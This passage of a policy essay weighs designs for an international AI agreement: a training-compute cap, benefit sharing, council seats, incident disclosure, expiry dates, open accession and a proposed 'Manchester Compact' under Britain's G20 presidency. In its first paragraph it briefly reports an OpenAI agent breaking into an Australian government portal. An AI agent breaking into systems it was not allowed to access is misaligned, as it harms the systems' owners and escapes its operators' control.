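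The proposal is much weaker as protection against catastrophe. Waslekar gives no reason to think that danger begins at 10²⁸ FLOP, which is ten thousand times the ceiling in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. The OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government portal in June 2026 probably ran on a model the cap would have allowed. Better methods would also make the cap less effective over time. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, by the first five-year review 10²⁸ FLOP would achieve what originally took over 200 times as much.

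Waslekar thinks Washington and Beijing may be more receptive than people expect, because both are wary of letting a few corporations become too powerful. Trump's hostility to strong regulation is evidence against this. Still, a limit is easiest to accept before it constrains anyone. The proposal may be most useful for getting inspections and a shared rule in place while the limit is still generous, then lowering it if the evidence supports doing so.

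### Terms that could win acceptance

Sharing the benefits of AI would address the complaint that the leading states profit from limits that hold others back. The Montreal Protocol's fund is a better precedent than the NPT's promises of nuclear technology, because it paid for specific costs and developing countries hold half the seats on the committee that runs it. An AI agreement could provide computing power for approved work. Waslekar's essay also proposes a neutral research laboratory, modelled on the international fusion project ITER, with training centres in India, Brazil and South Africa. A supplier could close Brazil's cloud account overnight, but would find it much harder to take away a laboratory that Brazil partly owned. Sharing costs money, and bargaining over the amounts takes time. Sharing may also spread capabilities the pact was meant to contain, so letting states use finished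 models is safer than giving them the weights.

Giving excluded states seats and rotating votes addresses their complaint that two governments make the rules. The outgoing board of the IAEA designates 13 of the next board's 35 members, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology, and the wider membership elects the other 22 by region. No member has a veto, yet the United States and the Soviet Union both accepted a board without one in the 1950s. An AI council of nine could guarantee seats to the United States and China and rotate the other seven. Adding members makes leaks more likely and decisions slower, though the council could let its technical staff act first in an emergency and then vote within days.

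Giving excluded states a right to see incident reports would address their complaint that they bear risks nobody tells them about. After the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt a convention that requires a state to notify others immediately of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and to provide specified information, including the accident's time, place and nature. An AI version would require governments to give up some secrecy, though they could withhold details that might help attackers. This is probably the easiest concession for Washington and Beijing to make, since it gives nobody a veto over their decisions.

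Expiry dates address the fear that a temporary privilege will become permanent, as many states think it did under the NPT in 1995. They don't delay the initial agreement, but limits can lapse with nothing to replace them, as New START's did. It would be safer to put the date on the founders' privileges and not on the limits. If Washington's and Beijing's vetoes lapsed after three years while the training cap continued, delay in agreeing on new terms would hurt the two governments most able to prevent it.

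Outside review of thresholds answers the complaint that the leading states set them to suit themselves. Under the Montreal Protocol, independent panels assess the science, and the parties can then tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The change binds every party after six months without a new ratification. That is quick for a treaty but may be slow for AI, so the parties to an AI agreement might shorten the period to one month. The reviewers would need confidential data on training runs, which companies will not want to hand over. The UN's scientific panel on AI could supply some of the reviewers.

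Open accession on equal terms answers the complaint about permanent second-class membership. The best precedent is the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. After years of failed talks, American, British and Soviet negotiators finished it in less than two weeks, then opened it to all countries under the same ban. More than a hundred others joined. The three founders kept one privilege, a veto over amendments. In 1991, other parties convened a conference to extend the ban to underground tests, but American and British opposition was enough to stop them. An AI pact that adopts the treaty's open accession should leave out the veto.

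### The Manchester Compact

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by his office on 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed using the presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. A few weeks earlier, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) had argued that middle powers increasingly see a need to cooperate and that Britain should help.

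The G20 would bring in many more states. Its members include the United States and China as well as India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. It decides by consensus, so Brazil can formally block a text just as the United States can. The European Union and the African Union are also members, which means that about half of the UN's 193 member states are represented, either directly or through one of those two bodies.

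The other half, including Kazakhstan, Vietnam, Pakistan and Chile, have no representation unless the host invites them. More than fifty countries share the single African Union seat, so each can participate only a little. Even full members depend on the host to some extent. Trump, for example, said he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 summit. The G20 is therefore still a club, but a larger and much more varied one than any the two powers have formed by themselves.

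Excluded states may try to move negotiations to the UN, as happened with international tax. The G20 and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, agreed on new rules against tax avoidance in 2015, and in 2016 invited other countries to join the project on an "equal footing". More than 140 eventually took part. But the main standards were already written, and in 2023 African governments led the General Assembly to vote for negotiating a tax convention at the UN instead. If Britain wants to avoid that, it should circulate a draft of the compact to countries outside the G20 well before the summit and publish their comments.

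Britain also has two weaknesses as a host. It signed the San Francisco Declaration, so Beijing may suspect that the compact serves Washington's coalition. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) also reports that Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. Britain would then be asking others to accept independent checks that it had not yet made law itself. The promise to disclose incidents could still be valuable, particularly if it covered incidents that Washington and Beijing report to each other.

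### Three designs

| | Closed two-state pact | Two-state core open to accession | Universal treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to start | Weeks or months | About the same, if the terms for joining are simple | Probably years |
| Say for outsiders | None | None at first, then whatever the accession terms provide | A part in writing the text |
| Likeliest resistance | Hedging, concealment and rival projects | Bargaining over seats and benefits | A great power stays out, or a few states block agreement |
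| Nearest precedent | The 1973 US–Soviet agreement | The 1963 test ban | The Law of the Sea convention |

Governments negotiated the Law of the Sea convention from 1973 to 1982. It entered into force in 1994, and the United States still hasn't joined. A universal AI treaty that took as long, and did not include one of the two countries it most needed, would protect nobody from a danger that arrived in the next few years.

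A closed pact makes sense for a hotline or a promise of self-restraint, which impose no obligations on other states. For a limit on AI training that applies to every state, an open core that others can join is the better design, but only if the founders write the terms of entry at the start. Those terms should include a vote on future limits and a date when the founders' special powers end. If the founders put this off, other states will have to negotiate the terms when they already depend on the founders for chips.
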